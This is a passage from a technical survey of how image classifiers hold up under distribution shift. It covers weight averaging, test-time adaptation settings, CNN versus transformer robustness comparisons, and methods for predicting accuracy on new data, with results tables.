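with a mixing weight α between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either of the originals. The table gives their results for a large CLIP model, with the shifted accuracy averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

| Model | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP (α = 0) | 76.6% | 73.4% |
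| Fine-tuned CLIP (α = 1) | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| WiSE-FT with the best α for each column | 87.1% | 77.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10 points but lowered it on the shifted data by nearly 5. The even mixture beat both original models on both measures, so in this case there was no need to trade one for the other.

The last row of the table is an oracle result, because finding the best α for the shifted average requires the labels of the shifted test images. It is only 0.5 points above the result for α = 0.5, which is itself 8.3 points above ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on a careful choice of α, which makes it much more convincing than a gain that appears at only one setting. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the images the model will be used on.

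That default isn't fully independent of the test data, since the evidence for it includes these five datasets. It may also work less well on other tasks. If zero-shot CLIP performs very poorly on a subject, such as tissue slides from a particular microscope, giving its weights half the mixture could lower accuracy. ImageNet accuracy is little help in choosing α, because the even mixture scores within 0.3 points of the best α, which is roughly the margin of error. To improve on the default, a developer needs labelled images from a comparable shift, as in WILDS.

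### What selection by ID accuracy can hide

Choosing models by in-distribution (ID) accuracy avoids using the shifted images, but it works only if models with higher ID accuracy also tend to have higher shifted accuracy. Studies have found a close relation of this kind, known as accuracy on the line, but in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) show real datasets on which models with higher ID accuracy have lower shifted accuracy. They argue that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of how they selected their models.

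In the earlier example of animals and backgrounds, suppose the background predicts the correct label for only half of the shifted pictures, and a researcher keeps the model with the best ID accuracy. That model relies entirely on the background and scores 50% under shift, while a discarded model that used only the animal would have scored 75%.

If every research group does the same, all the published models will rely heavily on the background. Nobody will report the models that rely on it less, so the inverse relation will be hidden, and differences in skill among the published models could even produce an upward-sloping line. A study that includes only the best ID model from each method therefore can't rule out a trade-off.

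Teney and colleagues argue persuasively that studies should plot every trained model, including those with mediocre ID accuracy, which takes almost no extra work once the models exist. But a developer can't use their findings to decide which of the less accurate models to choose. Most models with low ID accuracy are also worse on shifted data, and finding the useful exceptions requires shifted images or knowledge of which features will fail. An inverse relation between ID accuracy and accuracy on shifted data in some datasets doesn't show that such relations are common. Miller and colleagues included models trained with widely varying settings, so the tight line they found on CIFAR-10 can't be the result of keeping only the most accurate models.

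### Settings in test-time adaptation

Settings are especially hard to choose for test-time adaptation, because the model changes while it is classifying images and the user has no labels to check whether a learning rate is helping. In their study of adaptation methods for CLIP, Huang and colleagues measured how much such settings matter for two methods. One is TPT, the test-time prompt tuning described earlier, and the other is TPS, which shifts the list of numbers that represents each class description.

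| Setting | Effect on TPT | Effect on TPS |
|---|---|---|
| Best learning rate instead of the worst one tried | 5.3 points | 7.1 points |
| More altered copies of each image | 3.8 points | 7.5 points |
| Keeping only the confident copies | about 3.0 points | about 7.8 points |
| 20 adaptation steps instead of 1 | about 4 points | less than 0.8 points |

For comparison, TPT improves on unadapted CLIP by an average of 2.7 points over the four standard shifted sets, and TPS improves on it by 5.8. The choice of learning rate can therefore matter more than whether the model is adapted at all. Careful researchers may never use the worst learning rate tried, so 5.3 and 7.1 points are upper limits on the difference that reasonable choices would make.

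Changing a method's settings can also change its ranking. TPT's accuracy rose from 52.0% with one step to 56.1% with 20. The 52.0% figure suggests that Huang and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet-A, where TPT with its usual single step ranks ninth in their main comparison. A score of 56.1% would put it fourth, narrowly ahead of two newer methods. The extra steps raised the running time from 1,546 seconds to 23,943, so few users would want them, but a table that lists only accuracy wouldn't show the added time.

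Huang and colleagues conclude that the information taken from the test images matters more than heavy optimisation. The gains from using more copies and from filtering them support this for TPT and TPS. So do the results of ZERO, a method that drops TPT's prompt adjustment and lets the confident copies vote on the answer. It averages 60.9% on the four sets, compared with 59.9% for TPT. Researchers who propose a new way of adjusting the prompt should therefore give the older methods the same number of copies and the same filter.

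Papers on test-time adaptation could also follow the approach of WILDS. A researcher could choose the learning rate, the number of copies and the filter on one labelled shift, such as ImageNetV2, and then keep them fixed for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-C. If the method loses its advantage there, it depends on tuning that a user without labels can't do.

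## Comparing model families and predicting performance in use

Developers use shifted test sets to choose a kind of model to build on and to judge how well it will work on their users' images. The longest-running argument is over whether to use convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across the picture, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, and its self-attention layers can combine information from patches anywhere in the picture.

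### Early claims that transformers are more robust

Several papers reported in 2021 that transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks (CNNs). *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) examines two of them. Shao and colleagues had found that transformers resisted adversarial attacks better. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found that transformers trained on enough data did better on corrupted pictures and on pictures with misleading textures. Bai and colleagues objected that the papers compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters (adjustable numbers), with a transformer that has 86 million. The training data, length of training and data augmentation also differed.

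One study compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters. Both were trained only on ImageNet, for 100 passes through the data, and reached almost the same accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%.

Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S, a transformer, lost its advantage over ResNet-50 against adversarial attacks when they changed ResNet-50's activation function or training to match DeiT-S more closely. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 withstood a standard attack on 32.3% of images and DeiT-S on 40.3%. ResNet-50 also reached 40.3% when they gave it the smoother activation function that transformers use. Against attacks that paste textured patches onto the picture, ResNet-50 scored 19.7% and DeiT-S 47.7%. Training ResNet-50 with two of DeiT-S's augmentations raised its score to 52.4%.

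The strength of an adversarial attack can also affect how models compare. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S was more accurate than ResNet-50 under a very weak attack (22.1% versus 17.8%), but both scored zero under a standard one. Liu and colleagues say such differences in strength explain why two other papers disagree about transformers, and they recommend plotting accuracy over a range of attack strengths.

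On shifted images, a gap remained. Stylized-ImageNet, in the last column, consists of ImageNet pictures repainted with other textures.

| Network and training recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (error) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, its usual recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
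| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

The ImageNet-C figures from Bai and colleagues are probably plain average errors, although the paper labels them mCE, which is error relative to AlexNet's. Their figure of 57.9 is far below the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for a ResNet-50 of similar accuracy.

ImageNet-A is a poor test for this comparison because its makers kept only pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified. The other two sets are fairer, and DeiT-S still beats the best ResNet-50 on them by 4.3 and 2.2 points. Bai and colleagues chose that ResNet-50 recipe by its scores on the shifted sets, which should favour ResNet-50.

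The gap also persisted after distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. A ResNet-50 that imitated DeiT-S scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S that imitated a ResNet-50 scored 10.9%. With 300 passes of training, DeiT-S outperformed ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so Bai and colleagues compared it with ResNet-101, which is about twice the size of DeiT-S. DeiT-S scored 79.9% on ImageNet and ResNet-101 scored 80.2%, but DeiT-S led by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, 3.0 on ImageNet-C and 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet.

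Bai and colleagues concluded that self-attention-like architecture was the key to the difference. Their experiments support an effect of architecture but don't isolate self-attention, because ResNet-50 and DeiT-S also differ in how they divide the image, how they rescale their internal values and much else. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) followed up by training every network with the same 300-pass recipe and varying the convolutional design. Giving ResNet a stronger type of convolution raised its ordinary accuracy to DeiT's level but left it significantly less robust. The paper argues that convolutional networks can outperform transformers after further redesign, which would mean that self-attention isn't necessary.

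### Comparing newer convolutional networks

ResNet dates from 2015, several years before vision transformers. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) compares ConvNeXt with two kinds of transformer, ViT and Swin, and with BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 that borrows many design choices from transformers but has no self-attention. The main comparison used only models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger ImageNet collection, and then on the usual 1,000 classes. Pinto and colleagues prepared the test images in the same way for every model but kept each model's own training recipe, because forcing a shared recipe on two designs can handicap one of them.

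They also tested a few models trained only on the usual ImageNet data. The table compares two networks of almost equal size, ConvNeXt-B (88 million parameters) and Swin-B (87 million), each tested with its recommended image preparation.

| Network and training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet only | 83.7% | 73.7% | 51.7% | 35.8% | 38.3% |
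| Swin-B, ImageNet only | 83.1% | 72.1% | 47.2% | 34.4% | 32.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21k first | 85.5% | 75.4% | 62.5% | 52.6% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-21k first | 84.8% | 75.1% | 59.8% | 49.9% | 45.4% |

The convolutional network scores higher in every column, by at most 5.7 points. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k added less than 2 points on ImageNet for either network, but 10 to 17 points on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, much more than the gap between the networks. In a study that compared a transformer with extra training data and a convolutional network without it, the effect of the data could easily be mistaken for an effect of the architecture.

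Among the larger models in the main comparison, ConvNeXt-L leads Swin-L on three of the four shifted sets and trails on ImageNet-A, by 58.2% to 59.5%. ConvNeXt-XL has the highest accuracy on ImageNet and all four shifted sets, but it has 348 million parameters against Swin-L's 195 million. Pinto and colleagues' conclusion that neither family clearly wins rests more on confidence than on accuracy. They sorted predictions into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

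ECE = sum over bins of (share of images in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

If a model is 90% confident about every picture and gets 70% right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 20 points. ViT had the lowest error on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Under shift, Swin-L had the lowest error on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, ConvNeXt-B on ImageNetV2, and Swin-B on ImageNet-Sketch.

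Pinto and colleagues also tested the idea that self-attention helps a model avoid shortcuts. They joined a small picture of a handwritten digit to one of a vehicle, so that either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. When they randomized the vehicles after training, almost every network stayed near 100% accuracy, but when they randomized the digits, every network fell to roughly 50%, which is chance. Convolutional networks and transformers had therefore both learned the simpler digit and ignored the vehicle. In a separate test, they swapped the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt models were 2.9 to 3.6 points less accurate with a background from the wrong class than with one from the right class, and transformers were 4.0 to 4.5 points less accurate.

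### How image preparation changes the winner

In their main comparison, Pinto and colleagues prepared the images the same way for every model, which favoured some models. They shrank each picture to 256 × 256 pixels and cropped it to the central 224 × 224. A widely used software library has different recommended settings for each model, so they ran the tests again with those settings.

| Network | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, recommended | ImageNet-A, standard | ImageNet-A, recommended |
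|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152x4 (convolutional) | 78.2% | 84.5% | 30.8% | 58.5% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 85.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% | 59.0% |

Changing the image preparation reduced Swin-L's lead on ImageNet-A from almost 29 points to less than one, without any change to either network. The smallest BiT model rose from 11.0% to 26.9%, moving ahead of the smaller ViT. Pinto and colleagues kept the standard preparation for their main results because choosing the preparation separately for each model could amount to tuning on the test set. The comparison of ConvNeXt with the transformers came out the same either way.

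The early claim therefore holds only in a much narrower form. DeiT-S is more accurate than ResNet-50 on some shifted images when size, data and ordinary accuracy are similar. But the results for ConvNeXt show that this weakness isn't common to all convolutional networks, and differences in training data or image preparation can affect results more than the difference between architectures.

### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

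Two models with the same ImageNet accuracy can fail on different pictures. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compares a ConvNeXt and a ViT under two training methods. When trained on labels, both models have 85.5% ImageNet accuracy. When trained with CLIP's method, the ConvNeXt has 66.3% and the ViT 67.0%. Accuracy is therefore closely matched between architectures but differs by about 19 points between training methods.

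They first used ImageNet-X, which has human notes on 16 ways in which ImageNet pictures vary, such as pose, darkness and partly hidden objects. For each factor, they calculated

error ratio = (error on pictures with the factor) / (error on all pictures)

The two architectures had similar ratios for most factors. The CLIP models had lower ratios than the supervised ones, and Vishniakov and colleagues concluded that they make fewer mistakes relative to their accuracy. Part of this difference could come from the formula. Suppose an unusual texture adds 15 points of error to both kinds of ViT. The supervised model's error goes from 14.5% to 29.5%, a ratio of 2.0, while the CLIP model's goes from 33% to 48%, a ratio of 1.5. CLIP's ratio is lower because its starting error is higher. The ratios are more useful for comparing factors within one model, and texture had the highest ratio for all four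 models.

A second test used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Transformers chose the shape more often than ConvNeXts did, though the difference was very small among the CLIP models. CLIP models chose the shape more often than supervised ones. The CLIP transformer had the highest rate, 46.4%, so all the models chose texture more often than shape.

The supervised models had higher raw accuracy on most shifted versions of ImageNet, while the CLIP models did better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. This is compatible with CLIP's high effective robustness, since the CLIP models start from much lower ImageNet accuracy. A developer labeling ordinary photographs would choose a supervised model, and one working with drawings would choose CLIP. Vishniakov and colleagues note that the supervised models had trained on exactly the classes in these test sets,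 and they call for robustness benchmarks that don't depend on ImageNet.

The CLIP models were also overconfident, on both ordinary ImageNet pictures and ImageNet-R. An earlier study reached a different conclusion about CLIP's calibration. Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the earlier study tested OpenAI's original models, whereas they tested public copies trained on LAION. A property found in one set of CLIP models may therefore not hold for CLIP training in general.

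They left out self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, because these behaved much like supervised ones in early tests. The similarity may have arisen because the self-supervised models they tried had also had a final stage of training on ImageNet labels. Liu and colleagues included self-supervised models among 55 networks and found that both self-supervised learning and training on larger datasets substantially improved robustness to natural shifts. In the DINOv3 paper's comparison, given earlier, neither the self-supervised DINOv3 nor either of the two image-text models did best on every shifted set. Those models differ in both training images and training method, so the comparison can help someone choose a backbone but can't show which method causes more robustness.

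### Whether ImageNet gains carry over to practical tasks

Most of the test sets in these comparisons reuse ImageNet's classes, but many users need other classes. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) evaluated models pretrained on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six practical classification datasets. They chose datasets that people had collected to solve a task, such as sorting images from wildlife cameras or satellites, rather than to compare models.

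On several of the six datasets, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. This is a strong test because the models span 26 points of ImageNet accuracy, which covers most of the progress since AlexNet. On some tasks, changes such as data augmentation improved accuracy when better architectures did not. A developer choosing a network for wildlife cameras could therefore gain more from trying different augmentations than from switching to the network with the best ImageNet score.

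A model's accuracy on a practical task can predict its accuracy on a shifted version of that task even when its ImageNet accuracy predicts neither. Miller and colleagues found a close relation between models' accuracy on satellite images like those they had trained on and their accuracy on later ones. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt tested whether ImageNet accuracy indicates how well a model will do on such a task, so their results are compatible with the satellite finding.

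Differences between countries give another test that is closer to actual use. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) argues that standard ImageNet benchmarks rely on artificial corruptions or predefined criteria and miss much of the variety of real photographs. It uses two collections of household objects:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Regions |
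|---|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 38,000 | 96 | 4, covering 54 countries |
| GeoDE | 61,000 | 40 | 6 |

The study matches the classes in both collections to ImageNet's, so it can test many existing models without retraining them. The collections have consistent image quality and roughly equal numbers of pictures per region, so blurry photographs or a shortage of pictures from one region are unlikely to explain a difference in accuracy between regions. But the objects themselves differ, and an ImageNet class name may fit a stove in one country better than in another.

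Region labels can reveal a problem that overall accuracy hides. Suppose an older model gets 60% of pictures right in one region and 50% in another, while a newer model gets 85% and 65%. The newer model's average is 20 points higher, but the gap between the regions has doubled. Overall accuracy can also be far lower than ImageNet results suggest, as it was for SigLIP 2 on Dollar Street.

### Choosing which images to test physically

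Cameras add glare, blur and odd colours that corruption programs only imitate, but physical tests take time. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether quick synthetic tests can show which images are most likely to fail a physical one. They used two existing collections of ImageNet pictures that people had rephotographed, on a screen under 54 conditions and as prints under 162.

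Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers, including supervised, self-supervised and image-text models. For each classifier, they started with the original pictures it got right. They made 18 corrupted copies of each picture, using nine corruptions at two severities, and recorded the probability p that the classifier gave to the correct class. An image's score is the average:

U = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₈) / 18

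The physical test starts with the images that have the lowest U. A failure is an image that the classifier gets right in the original but wrong in the new photograph. For mild conditions, the table shows the share of all failures found by testing the riskiest 20% of images. Testing a random 20% of images would find about 20% of the failures.

| How the images were ranked | Failures found, screens | Failures found, prints |
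|---|---|---|
| Probability averaged over corrupted copies (U) | 67% | 45% |
| Confidence on the original image | 58% | 36% |
| Probability averaged over 18 geometric and brightness changes | 60% | 37% |

Ranking images by U caught about 9 percentage points more of the failures than ranking them by the classifier's confidence on the original image, which requires no extra computation. To check whether U only identified difficult classes, Wei and colleagues replaced each image's U with that of another image from the same class. They measured the ranking by the probability that a failing image is ranked as riskier than one that survives, where 0.5 is chance. With the swapped scores, this probability fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 for screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 for prints, so most of the useful information was specific to the image.

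Under extreme print conditions, the ranking scored 0.51, which is near chance. Even a perfect ranking would have helped little, because almost all the images failed. If a share f of the images fails and the budget covers a share q, a test can find at most a share min(1, q/f) of the failures. For example, if 90% of the images fail and the budget covers 20%, a test can find at most 22% of the failures.

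U's advantage also depends on the budget. When Wei and colleagues could test only 10% of the images, two simpler scores beat U on prints. One of them is the share of corrupted copies that the classifier gets right. The budgets don't include the computing time for 18 extra predictions per image. People have not yet checked the new photographs, so some failures may come from pictures that nobody could recognise.

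### Predicting how accurate a model will be

A score that finds risky images for one model doesn't necessarily help to compare models. Wei and colleagues tested this separately by using each classifier's synthetic results to predict its accuracy on the mild recaptures. For each group of models, they fitted a regression to the other groups, whose real results they knew, and applied it to the group left out. The table gives the average prediction error in percentage points. Each row adds information to that used in the row above.

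| Information used | Error, screens | Error, prints |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 4.87 | 6.62 |
| Plus accuracy, confidence and similar averages from corrupted images | 2.69 | 3.03 |
| Plus estimates of image-by-image changes that ignore which image is which | 2.88 | 3.35 |
| Plus the actual image-by-image changes, such as how often the answer changes | 3.00 | 2.25 |

Using ordinary averages from corrupted images roughly halved the error. Also tracking individual images, the feature that made U useful, improved the predictions for prints but slightly worsened them for screens.

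Taori and colleagues found that a model's robustness to synthetic changes is a poor predictor of its robustness to natural shifts such as ObjectNet. The difference may be that photographing a screen or print produces blur and brightness changes much like the synthetic ones, while ObjectNet changes viewpoints and surroundings.

These predictions estimate each model's accuracy, but Wei and colleagues don't test whether they identify the best model. With typical errors of 2 to 3 points, the predictions would often put two closely matched models in the wrong order. They also require real recapture results for other models, so they can't fully replace physical testing.

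### Predicting accuracy without labels

Users often have pictures from their own cameras but no labels for them. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy from unlabelled data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, 27 of images and two of text.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), one of the better methods, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled ID images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. It then uses the share of shifted images above the same threshold as the predicted accuracy. For example, if a model gets 80% of ID images right and its confidence exceeds 0.6 on 80% of them, the threshold is 0.6. If its confidence exceeds 0.6 on 55% of the shifted images, ATC predicts 55% accuracy. A second method, Agreement, measures how often different models give the same answer, which requires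 no labels. On many datasets, plotting models' agreement on shifted images against their agreement on ID images gives much the same line as plotting their accuracy.

Yu and colleagues scored each method by Spearman's rank correlation between its predictions and the models' actual accuracies:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [n(n² − 1)]

for n models. They call a method effective on a dataset if ρ is above 0.7. For roughly normal scores, this means putting at least three-quarters of the pairs of models in the right order. Some of their results follow.

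| Shifted dataset | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife at new cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumours at a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
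| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

They conclude that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. This is fair for the average method but understates how well the best ones do. In their results, Agreement has a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, including the non-synthetic ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

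However, a high correlation on ImageNetV2 is weak evidence that a method is useful, because ordinary ImageNet accuracy already predicts the order of models there almost perfectly. ODP-Bench doesn't test ordinary accuracy alongside its ten methods, so it's hard to tell how much they improve on it. Agreement also seems to fail where ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor. On the tumour images, models with equal ID accuracy can differ enormously in performance, and agreement tends to rank the better ones lower.

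The methods do worst on groups defined by a spurious correlation, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Yu and colleagues suggest that models are confidently wrong about such pictures, which would cause errors in any method that relies on confidence. To support this, they measured the correlations separately for each class in PACS, a set of photographs and artwork that lacks such a strong shortcut, and found no similar failure. Sampling noise probably also contributes, since the smallest of these groups, blond men in the CelebA portraits, has only 180 pictures.

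The kind of model also affects how accurate the predictions are. On PACS, ATC and two of the other leading methods ranked models more accurately when the models started from CLIP or self-supervised weights than when they started from supervised ones. Most methods' predictions were less accurate for a transformer than for ResNet-50.

### Each deployment set is one chosen shift

Wildlife photographs, household objects and recaptured prints are closer to actual use than sketches or added noise, but each collection still covers one shift that somebody chose. Results from one often don't carry over to another. Agreement ranks models well on satellite images and badly on tumour images, although both come from practical tasks. Even within a single kind of use, the recapture study's ranking of print failures was good under mild conditions but near chance under extreme ones. Before collecting any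 labels, a developer with a new camera usually can't tell which of these results applies.

A labelled sample from the intended setting gives more direct evidence, and it doesn't have to be very large. If two models differ in whether they are right on 10% of the pictures, the margin of error for the difference in their accuracies is about

1.96 × √(0.10 / n)

With 500 pictures this is 2.8 points, and with 5,000 it is 0.9. A fairly small sample is therefore enough to detect large differences between models. The sample represents only the cameras, places and dates it came from, so a developer who later installs cameras elsewhere would need a new sample.
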